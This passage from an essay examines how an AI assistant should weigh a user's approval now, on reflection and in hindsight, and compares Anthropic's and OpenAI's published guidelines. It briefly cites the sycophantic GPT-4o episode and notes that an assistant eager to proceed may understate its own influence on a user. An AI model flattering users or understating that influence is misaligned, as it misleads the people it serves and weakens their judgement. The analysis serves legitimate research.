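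The more the assistant has influenced a person, the less it should count that person's approval as evidence that a choice is good. Suppose the assistant starts out 50% sure that a choice is good. If Alice would approve of 90% of good choices and only 30% of bad ones, her approval raises this to 75%. But if months of reassurance from the assistant mean that she would approve of 95% of good choices and 90% of bad ones, her approval raises it only to about 51%. The assistant has to estimate its own influence to apply this rule, and an assistant that is inclined to go ahead has an incentive to underestimate it. It might be better for the developer to decide in advance how much to discount approval.

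Alice can make some of these decisions herself. On a calm afternoon, she could tell the assistant to hold any angry email until morning but never to delay a message about an emergency. Like a self-binding directive, her instruction gives an earlier verdict authority over some later ones, but she chooses which ones, so the assistant has less to guess.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 to describe the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. The document lists things Claude should balance, including what a user is asking for, the deeper goal behind the request, the user's right to make decisions about their own life, and their long-term flourishing. It doesn't rank present, reflective and hindsight approval.

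On autonomy, Anthropic mostly favours the present verdict. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. Anthropic also tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

Anthropic uses the reflective verdict to judge reliance, accepting the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Anthropic doesn't specify how to idealise the user, or whether to start from the user before or after a year of relying on Claude. Claude may also conclude from other evidence that dependence isn't in someone's interest, so the user's endorsement isn't the only standard.

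Anthropic applies something close to a hindsight verdict to wellbeing when it says it wants people to leave their interactions with Claude feeling better off. Flattery could also leave a user feeling that way. But Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good and not out of compulsion. It treats flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. These are largely standards for how Claude should treat people, and Claude can apply them without predicting whether anyone will approve.

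OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about an earlier version of the spec, says the company's models should help users "make their own best decisions". The models should avoid steering users with an agenda, but should also try to understand users' goals, clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback when appropriate. This leaves the decision with the user and tries to improve the judgement behind it, so it amounts to a better-informed present verdict. OpenAI's clearest statement on longer-term effects is its promise, after the GPT-4o episode, to give more attention to long-term satisfaction. That is a hindsight standard, and it is open to the same problem as Alice's approval of being soothed.

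These documents are evidence of what the companies intend, but a model may behave differently. Anthropic says Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and it promises to be open about the differences. The sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, was not helping people make their own best decisions. Sharma and colleagues' study is better evidence of how Claude behaves, but its main sample predates the constitution, so it can't show the constitution's effect.

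Researchers could test models more directly by giving them conflicts like Alice's, keeping the request the same but varying the reason for the change of mind. They could check whether a model asks before acting, mentions the earlier instruction fairly, and treats a craving differently from a doctor's clearance. To learn whether users would, on reflection, endorse relying on the assistant, researchers would also have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who had used a different assistant or none.
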